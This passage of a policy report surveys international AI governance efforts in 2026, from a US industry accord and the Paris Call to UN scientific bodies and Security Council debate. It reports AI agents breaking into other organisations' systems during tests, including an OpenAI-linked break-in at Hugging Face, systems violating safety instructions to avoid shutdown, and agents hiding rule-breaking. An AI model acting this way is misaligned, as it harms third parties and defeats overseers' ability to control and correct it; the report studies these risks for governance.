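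- monitoring of models during training and deployment, for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical threats, and to make sure that models don't hack into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and sees that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these.

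The concern about hacking came from incidents at OpenAI and other companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident. Unlike most of the Seoul frameworks, the accord clearly covers what models do during training as well as after release.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. It creates no legal duties, although the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances room for innovation with regulation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. Alex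 Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. NPR reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

The external auditor is the most valuable addition, because a company that tests its own models has an interest in passing them. But the accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, a strict auditor risks losing the client. The companies do plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could limit this problem if the standards are demanding.

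On 3 December, officials met the accord's signatories and set deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The public will therefore soon be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor.

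Other countries gain little directly from this. The auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's board, so a foreign government has no right to see it, even if an AI agent has broken into that government's systems. Foreign users would still benefit if the controls worked, since the same companies serve them.

### The Paris Call

France tried to get governments and companies to sign the same text. On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together about 50 participants, some in Paris and others by video, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The meeting followed talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarizes the promises in detail.

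Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, using the work of the international network of safety institutes. The evaluations will focus on cyber attacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers will let qualified independent experts evaluate their models.

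The signatories will strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. They will study whether to create a special international mechanism for this. Governments also plan to open secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

**Shutdown and responsibility.** Developers will set up ways to interrupt their models' operation, strengthen internal oversight and tell the public about known capabilities, limits and risks. Policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

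The repository could improve on the Seoul frameworks. Companies now report on their own tests in whatever form they like, so a foreign ministry without technical staff can't easily compare their reports. The promise on incidents could let investigators work without a company's invitation, which METR needed at OpenAI. But the signatories have so far agreed only to study a mechanism, so an affected government still has no office to call.

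Six states and ten companies signed at the start. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which follows the Canadian government's announcement, also lists four research and civil society groups, LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. The Call remains open to others, but no one else seems to have joined by early December 2026.

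Several participants in the meeting were not on this list, including the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an early supporter, but the other published lists do not. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

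Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Google and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments, the New Delhi commitments and the White House accord, so they do not oppose voluntary promises in general. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed all four agreements, and Microsoft has signed all but the White House accord.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Call is too weak, and the criticism is fair. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, so each developer can still decide for itself what is too dangerous, as under the Seoul commitments. The text published by the Élysée refers to the "urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results", but Libnanews points out that the French announcement gives no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that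 he had no objection to the statement's contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

France would probably have had fewer company signatures, or none, if it had insisted on penalties. That is a less convincing defence of the governments, which could have agreed among themselves on a date for opening the repository or a deadline for warning one another about an incident.

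### A checklist for judging a promise

A government deciding how much weight to give a company's promise can ask five questions: exactly who made it, whether an outsider could tell if it had been kept, when it must be kept by, who other than the company will check, and what happens if it is broken. The table applies these questions to the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework and the Paris promise to set up ways of interrupting a model.

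| | Seoul: publish a safety framework | Paris Call: be able to interrupt a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Named actor** | Yes. Each company signed by name. | Partly. Ten companies signed, but the promise applies to developers of advanced models, and some of the ten may not see themselves that way. |
| **Measurable act** | Mostly. Anyone can look for the document, though researchers differ on which documents count. | Partly. A company can demonstrate a switch, but it is harder to prove that the switch would stop agents already running on other people's computers. |
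| **Date** | Yes. The Paris summit of February 2025. | None announced. |
| **Outside checker** | None appointed. Researchers counted the frameworks on their own initiative. | Possibly. Independent experts who evaluate the models could test this too. |
| **Consequence** | Only bad publicity. Eight of 20 companies had still not published after nine months. | None announced. |

The Seoul promise did fairly well with only the first three: named actors, a visible act and a date. Researchers didn't need anyone's permission to count which companies had delivered, and most of the companies did publish. But those three features could not ensure that the documents were good or get the remaining eight companies to publish. For that, a government needs an outside checker who can judge the contents and a consequence that a company would notice.

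The Paris promise on shutdown matters more but is much less definite. Governments could make it more definite without a treaty, for example by asking each developer to show a safety institute by June 2027 that it can stop every running copy of its newest model within an hour, and to let the institute publish the result. A government could refuse to buy from a company that failed or refused the test. Companies with large public contracts would then have a reason to cooperate, but a developer that sells nothing to governments could still ignore the request.

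## Building scientific evidence that governments accept

Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about what to demand from companies and from one another. Negotiators therefore like to agree on the facts before they discuss duties. Agreed facts also help small countries, which can't afford to check what companies and larger governments tell them.

The usual precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A UN advisory body used the IPCC as the model for the scientific panel on AI that it proposed in September 2024, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). But the two bodies that now assess AI for governments have not adopted the IPCC's most distinctive practice, in which governments approve a summary of the science line by line.

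### How governments approve climate science

The IPCC has 195 member states and does no research of its own. Hundreds of experts review what other scientists have published and produce a new set of reports every five to seven years, according to Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments take part at almost every stage:

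1. **Outline.** After a planning meeting of experts, governments decide whether to produce a report and agree on its scope, timetable and budget.
2. **Authors.** Governments and observer organisations suggest experts. An elected committee called a bureau picks authors from these lists and can add others whose publications it knows. It aims for a range of views, a balance of men and women, some newcomers, and normally at least two authors from developing countries.
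3. **Review.** Other experts comment on a first draft, usually for eight weeks. Governments and experts then get at least eight weeks to comment on a second draft.
4. **Approval.** Governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line. They "accept" the much longer report behind it without discussing each line.

De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes the last stage, which usually takes a week. Delegates propose changes while the authors, sitting on a podium, judge whether each change still fits the research. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they talk to the authors in a corridor or at the back of the room. If many do, one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country chair a separate meeting, which can last for days. If there is still no consensus on a sentence, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or agree to delete the sentence.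 Authors have some power too, and once saved a paragraph on climate justice by threatening to resign.

This procedure makes it awkward for a government to dispute a finding in climate negotiations after approving it. According to Reuters, IPCC findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's commitment to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, and international courts have cited them. But a government can still let a summary pass without accepting everything in it. In 2018 the United States did this with the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, stating for the record that it did not endorse all the findings. At that year's UN climate conference it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

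Line-by-line approval can also weaken the content. De Pryck describes conflicts over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on whether the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Several governments wanted both left out of the summary because they could have affected the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Authors complained that the summary had become one written by policymakers instead of for them.

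The IPCC's current cycle shows how slow the process can become. Governments have failed six times since 2024 to agree on when to publish the next three main reports, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three by 2028, in time for a UN review of progress on climate change. Saudi Arabia, India and Russia are among those who want two of the reports in 2029, arguing that reviewers and governments need more time. On 4 December 2026 the members finally agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

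AI changes too quickly for such a cycle. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow about 380-fold in five years. Line-by-line approval would also let the American and Chinese governments object to any sentence about their own companies.

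### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how developers can reduce them. The governments at Bletchley Park asked for the report in 2023, and Britain commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio chairs the work, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

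More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and under Bengio's leadership they had full discretion over its contents (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Governments and international organisations nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the chair but gives only technical feedback on the text (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026, list of contributors). This arrangement makes a yearly edition possible, because a government that dislikes a finding can't have its nominee veto it and has to persuade the experts that it is wrong.

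Thirty countries, including the United States and China, backed the first full edition, published in January 2025, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. A government backs the report by nominating an adviser, which doesn't mean that it agrees with the findings. Bengio confirmed that the United States declined to back the second edition, published on 3 February 2026. The three organisations still backed it, as did Britain and the 28 other countries that IISD lists. Nine of these are in Asia and the Pacific (China, India, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Singapore, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand), eight in Europe (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Switzerland and Ukraine), four in the Middle East (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Israel and Türkiye), four in the Americas (Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile) and three in Africa (Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda).

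In the second edition, the experts found that AI had continued to improve and there was more evidence of real harm. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) lists their three categories of harm: malicious use, such as cyber attacks; malfunctions, such as misleading answers; and wider effects, such as those on jobs. The experts said that by 2030 progress could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. When a moderator at the New Delhi summit asked what had changed since the first edition, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of agents that can work on their own for long periods, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

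The team also published two short updates in late 2025 because so much was changing between editions. In the November update, the team counted the companies that had published safety frameworks.

The report has had little visible effect on what governments sign. Less than three weeks after the second edition appeared, Britain, China and India, which had all nominated advisers, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not contain the word "risk". They might have found it harder to ignore a summary they had approved themselves.

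### The UN Scientific Panel

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel in August 2025. Its 40 members assess AI's opportunities and risks, but they don't cover military uses. An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40 candidates for their expertise, aiming for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and gave "due consideration" to people governments had nominated. No country may have more than two members, and China, Germany and the United States each have two.

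In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the members to three-year terms, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

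The Panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. When the Panel presented its first report, a journalist asked why it had not recommended an international body to check new models before release. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, replied that recommendations would politicise the work and make it harder to provide evidence. Ressa added that a report without recommendations was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila, according to a United Nations transcript.

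That preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened. The members wrote it in about a month and a half. It represents a "broad consensus", so no member has to agree with every point. Ressa called it the "floor" of their concern because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The main findings were:

- **Progress.** AI is improving quickly at writing software, mathematics and science. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and helped radiologists find breast cancer earlier.
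- **Concentration.** The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.
- **Control.** There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
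- **Capacity.** Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

The Panel also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but may get it too late to act.

The Panel published its first thematic brief, on AI agents, on 21 September 2026, ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in ended. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The Panel found all three in the break-in. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the Panel's members were more worried that current training methods can produce agents that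 knowingly break safety instructions and hide it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It argues that stopping these agents did not prove that people could control more capable ones. It also notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is close to an argument for international incident reporting. The Panel does not recommend such reporting, but presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options.

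The first comprehensive report is due in 2027. According to the Panel's website, quoted in beSpacific's *UN*, the next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Climate change | Abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
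| **Experts** | An elected bureau picks authors, largely from lists that governments and observers supply | A chair leads over 100 experts; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| **Governments' power over the text** | They approve the summary line by line | Their nominees give technical feedback | None |
| **Policy recommendations** | No | No | No |
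| **Pace** | Every five to seven years | Editions in 2025 and 2026, with two short updates between them | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| **United States** | Left in January 2026 | Backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one | Voted against appointing the members |

The United States has withdrawn its support from the IPCC and the Safety Report and opposed the UN Panel, although the three give governments very different amounts of control. Offering it a veto over the wording would therefore probably not be enough to regain its support.

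### Testing models together

Bengio's team and the UN Panel mostly review others' research. Governments can also produce evidence through their AI safety institutes, which formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to DSIT, the British science and technology department. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

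The network has published three joint testing exercises. In the second, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, the institutes tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In 2025, they tested agents in the third exercise, which Britain's institute, the UK AISI, summarises in *International joint testing exercise*.

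Singapore led one half of the third exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers had two models act as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, with about 1,200 simulated tools. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked those judgments. In English, the agents passed about 40% of the time. The best result in any language was 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The highest scores in an earlier exercise based on conversations were about 99%, but the exercises used different models and topics, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

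The automated judges were also unreliable. One disagreed with the human checkers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. Using a model as a judge is much cheaper than paying people to read every record, but a country that relied on one could easily conclude that an agent was safer than it was.

Britain led the other half, which covered cybersecurity. Institutes ran two openly available models through standard hacking tests and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process on each task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. However, the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated their abilities. Two governments could get different results for the same model just because one set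 up its test badly.

Governments learn more from the exercises about how to test models than about which models are dangerous. In the third exercise, the institutes kept the models anonymous and said they were mainly interested in methods. They finished their first guidance on good practice around the time they met in Seoul in July 2026. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Governments would need common methods like these to agree on thresholds for severe risks.

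The members do not contribute equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from checking results to designing tasks on fraud and phishing, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. The United States did not take part in the third exercise.

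### Duplication and the choice of experts

The two AI assessments overlap a good deal. Both cover the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, both avoid recommendations, and Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. The UN says in its FAQ that the Panel fills a gap by providing continuing assessments instead of "one-off reports", but the Safety Report has had two editions and two updates.

There are better reasons to keep both the Panel and the Safety Report. The Panel answers to all UN member states and covers subjects such as education, agriculture and human rights that matter to countries without frontier AI companies. The Safety Report can go deeper into technical risks, and the Assembly can't end it by a vote. But the same specialists may write similar chapters twice, and because the two have the same leaders, agreement between them is weaker confirmation. They could divide the work.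 For example, the Panel could cite the Safety Report on technical risks and focus on effects in poorer countries.

A second worry is that politics decides who counts as an expert. Ukraine, which abstained in the Assembly's vote, objected to the Russian nominee, alleging close links to state institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. Since the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not oppose one member without opposing the rest. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, which should help, but disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a research group that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and a sceptical government could use that to dismiss the findings as advocacy.

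The IPCC has the same problem, since its authors come largely from lists that governments help to compile. Readers can check the reasoning, which protects them in both cases. The IPCC publishes drafts, reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, Britain urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreements. Ressa said in July that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work, and that scientists from every region had reached the same conclusions from the same evidence. Her account is encouraging, but she was presenting the result as a co-chair.

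### Old reports and missing data

The preliminary report came out on 1 July, but its figures ran only to May 2026. Ten days after it was published, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers. At the rates the Panel cites, the length of tasks that agents can handle grows three- to eightfold in the year between annual reports. Short briefs are the best available way to keep the evidence current, and the September brief shows that the Panel can produce one within weeks. But briefs get less review. The Panel released the September brief as an "advance unedited version" and plans to post updates.

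Dependence on companies is harder to fix. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* says the Panel found that existing safety tools often rely on limited test data that companies choose to disclose. The September brief had the same weakness, because it drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation METR conducted on terms OpenAI had agreed to. The Panel could not send its own investigators. Secretary-General António Guterres could only encourage experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it, as dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports.

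Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator needs not only access but also the freedom to choose its own methods, publish without the developer's approval, and repeat its tests when a new model appears. A developer that can withdraw access can discourage unfavorable findings without censoring anyone. Governments could reduce this dependence on developers by giving their institutes a legal right to test models and requiring companies to report serious incidents in a form that the Panel can use. The United States could do the most, because it has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, but it voted against appointing the Panel.

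## Working through the United Nations

In September 2024 a group of UN advisers proposed the Scientific Panel and a regular policy meeting, where governments would use the panel's evidence to work towards a common framework for AI. Member states created both but dropped the framework during the negotiations. The meeting became the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI without having to agree on anything. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General asked governments to develop a framework after all.

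### From the advisers' report to the Global Digital Compact

Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. It had about 40 members from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) traces the idea to a 2020 UN plan for digital cooperation. The members served as individuals and reported to Guterres, so governments could not amend or veto what they wrote and did not have to accept it.

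They recommended a scientific panel similar to the UN's existing ones on climate change and atomic radiation. They also wanted a recurring dialogue that would draw on the panel's expertise and work towards a multilateral framework, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* explains. The main argument for doing this at the UN was that many countries take no part in the prominent international initiatives on AI. The United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the number at 118.

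The General Assembly had already agreed on AI in general terms. In March 2024 it adopted a resolution led by the United States on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. On 1 July it adopted one led by China on capacity-building. Both passed by consensus, so neither government blocked the other's text.

The Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy, turned the advisers' two main proposals into commitments. The Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a longer text, the Pact for the Future. Any member state could ask for changes to either text during the negotiations, and diplomats tried to satisfy everyone. When Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact on the day of adoption, a large majority voted not to consider it. A single objecting state can therefore weaken an Assembly text during negotiations, but can't block it if enough other states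 support it.

Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, called the Compact the first universal agreement on AI governance. But it isn't binding, and it left the membership and rules of the two new bodies to later talks. The advisers had also proposed a global fund for AI, but in the Compact governments only asked the Secretary-General to work out voluntary ways to pay for capacity-building.

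### Negotiating resolution 79/325

The later talks began in January 2025, led by the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain. As "co-facilitators", they wrote the drafts but could not decide what went into them. They took edits from governments, added compromises where states disagreed and circulated the result, according to a letter that the United Nations (2025) published in June. Governments went through the first full draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, as the official timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* shows. Companies, researchers and campaign groups could submit ideas for three weeks in February and attend two sessions, but could not edit the text.

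CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, from a project that helps civil society groups follow digital policy, describes the successive drafts. The main changes were:

| Draft | Date in 2025 | What it added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| First full draft | 19 March | Set out the composition and working methods of both bodies |
| First revision | 15 May | Gave a committee of 20 the job of appointing the Scientific Panel |
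| Second revision | 4 June | Cut much of the detail |
| Third revision | 24 June | Excluded military AI; planned a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision | 17 July | Replaced the planned resolution with a negotiated declaration |
| Final text | 26 August | Replaced the declaration with consultations on "common understandings" |

The most important loss was the negotiated text planned to follow the Dialogue. Under the third revision, diplomats would have prepared a resolution on AI governance before 2027, when member states are due to review the Compact. CADE reports that this plan was contentious. A resolution could have created further UN bodies, and even a declaration would have carried governments' endorsement. In the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" to contribute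 to the review. These understandings have no set form, and governments don't have to act on them.

A single government could hold up the result because the negotiations used a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects by a deadline. The two co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put the fourth revision under this procedure on 17 July and set the deadline for 1 p.m. the next day. At least one delegation probably objected, because the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025), sent in August, lists a fifth revision. Under this procedure, a government that wants to weaken a text without opposing it in public can object by letter and leave the co-facilitators to find softer wording.

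Governments also limited the resolution to non-military AI. The third revision stated this limit, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The fourth, which the United Nations (2025) published, also applied it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, so neither body can take up military AI on its own initiative.

The final text also dropped the appointment committee. Member states would have elected half of the committee and the Secretary-General would have appointed the rest, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. Instead, the Secretary-General and the Assembly choose the panel's members, which is simpler but allowed the United States to demand a vote on the whole list in February 2026.

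The resolution also provided no new money, so the Secretary-General has to find staff for both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", and delegates from developing countries depend on voluntary contributions for their travel. With these changes made, the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The United States let it pass, though it voted against the Panel's members six months later.

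### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. It is always held alongside a UN event that many delegates already attend, which helps small countries that can't afford another trip. It has two co-chairs, who in 2026 were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Four UN offices jointly serve as its secretariat. The United Nations (2026) lists four themes for the first meeting: AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

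The Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary in their own name, and governments do not negotiate an outcome. Delegations therefore cannot block any wording in the summary, and their governments are not committed to what it says.

The co-chairs spent six months gathering views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). Participants could also propose how to run the Dialogue and which existing efforts it should build on. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, praise this openness but could not tell how far the organisers would follow the advice.

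The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. Immediately after the meeting, the co-chairs gave a figure of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The two counts probably used different methods. If 163 countries took part, that is about 45 more than at the New Delhi summit.

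Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never joined any discussion on AI, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. This can't be literally true, because every UN member could take part in the Assembly's talks on AI. But the figure is close to the UN's earlier count of 118 countries missing from AI initiatives outside the UN, which suggests that the Dialogue reached governments that the summits had not.

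The co-chairs saw agreement emerging on four points, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI could do much for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build their own capacity, since access alone is not enough.
- Gaps in connectivity, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
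- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to cooperate because every country belongs to it.

Almost any government could accept these points. None of them covers frontier models or loss of control, although the Scientific Panel had presented its findings on both in Geneva. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, OpenAI started the experiments that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

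### Complaints about access and substance

Five coalitions of civil society groups jointly assessed the meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They welcomed the meeting but thought women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part and people outside government had few chances to talk directly with governments. They asked the secretariat to help people from developing countries obtain visas, confirm speakers' places on the list, and make any changes to panels at least two weeks in advance. The organisers could fix most of these problems before the next session, in New York in May 2027, without a decision by member states.

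The coalitions' substantive demands are harder to meet. They want the Dialogue to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, such as biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring and systems that make chemical or biological weapons easier to build. The four points of agreement contain no such list. The coalitions argue that the Assembly already accepted the principle in its American-led resolution of March 2024, which called on states to stop using AI systems that can't comply with human rights law.

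Aneja and Gupta object that the Dialogue's organisers framed limited access to AI as a shortage to overcome. They say the discussion rarely addressed who profits when a "brittle and risky" technology spreads, or whether it works well enough to help poor countries. Speakers worried about the concentration of power but seldom named the companies or governments responsible. Aneja and Gupta also point out that researchers and campaigners had documented many of the same harms years earlier, so another forum for describing them adds little. They call for enforceable red lines and compulsory disclosure by companies.

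The co-chairs have no authority to meet these demands. Governments would have to negotiate a text to create enforceable rules, and in 2025 they removed even the plan for a declaration. Aneja and Gupta also complain that the discussions leave out warfare, but this too follows from the wording of the resolution. The Dialogue is better suited to their more modest suggestions, such as standard terms for governments that buy AI systems, or a common form for reporting incidents, which regulators could use without waiting for a treaty.

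### The Security Council

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can legally require every UN member to act, for example by imposing sanctions, if it decides that something threatens international peace. A decision needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

The Council has occasionally used these powers to make general rules. In 2004 it passed resolution 1540, which requires all states to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could in theory pass a similar resolution requiring states to report serious AI incidents, or to stop developers from releasing models that give substantial help with such weapons.

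The Council had discussed AI several times before 2026. In December 2024, Guterres told it that every moment of delay in setting international limits increased the risk for everyone, according to UN Geneva (2024). But the meeting of 23 September 2026 was its first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the loss of human control, the Center on International Cooperation reports. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. It argued that the Council should address the subject because AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

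Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, spoke first among the invited experts, who included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn one another about new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes these proposals. Altman also supported international incident reporting, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reports that Amodei did too.

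Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, because comparable American tools had more restrictions (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). This complicates the design of common safeguards, because restrictions that stop a model from helping attackers may also stop it from helping their targets.

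The United States rejected any international control of AI and wanted the Council to focus on sharing practices that help each government build its own expertise. China called for closer cooperation, stronger regulation and open-source development, and accused "certain major Powers" of using a technological monopoly to seek digital hegemony, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, and wanted dialogue to remain between governments and rest on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). France urged states to write common rules within the UN.

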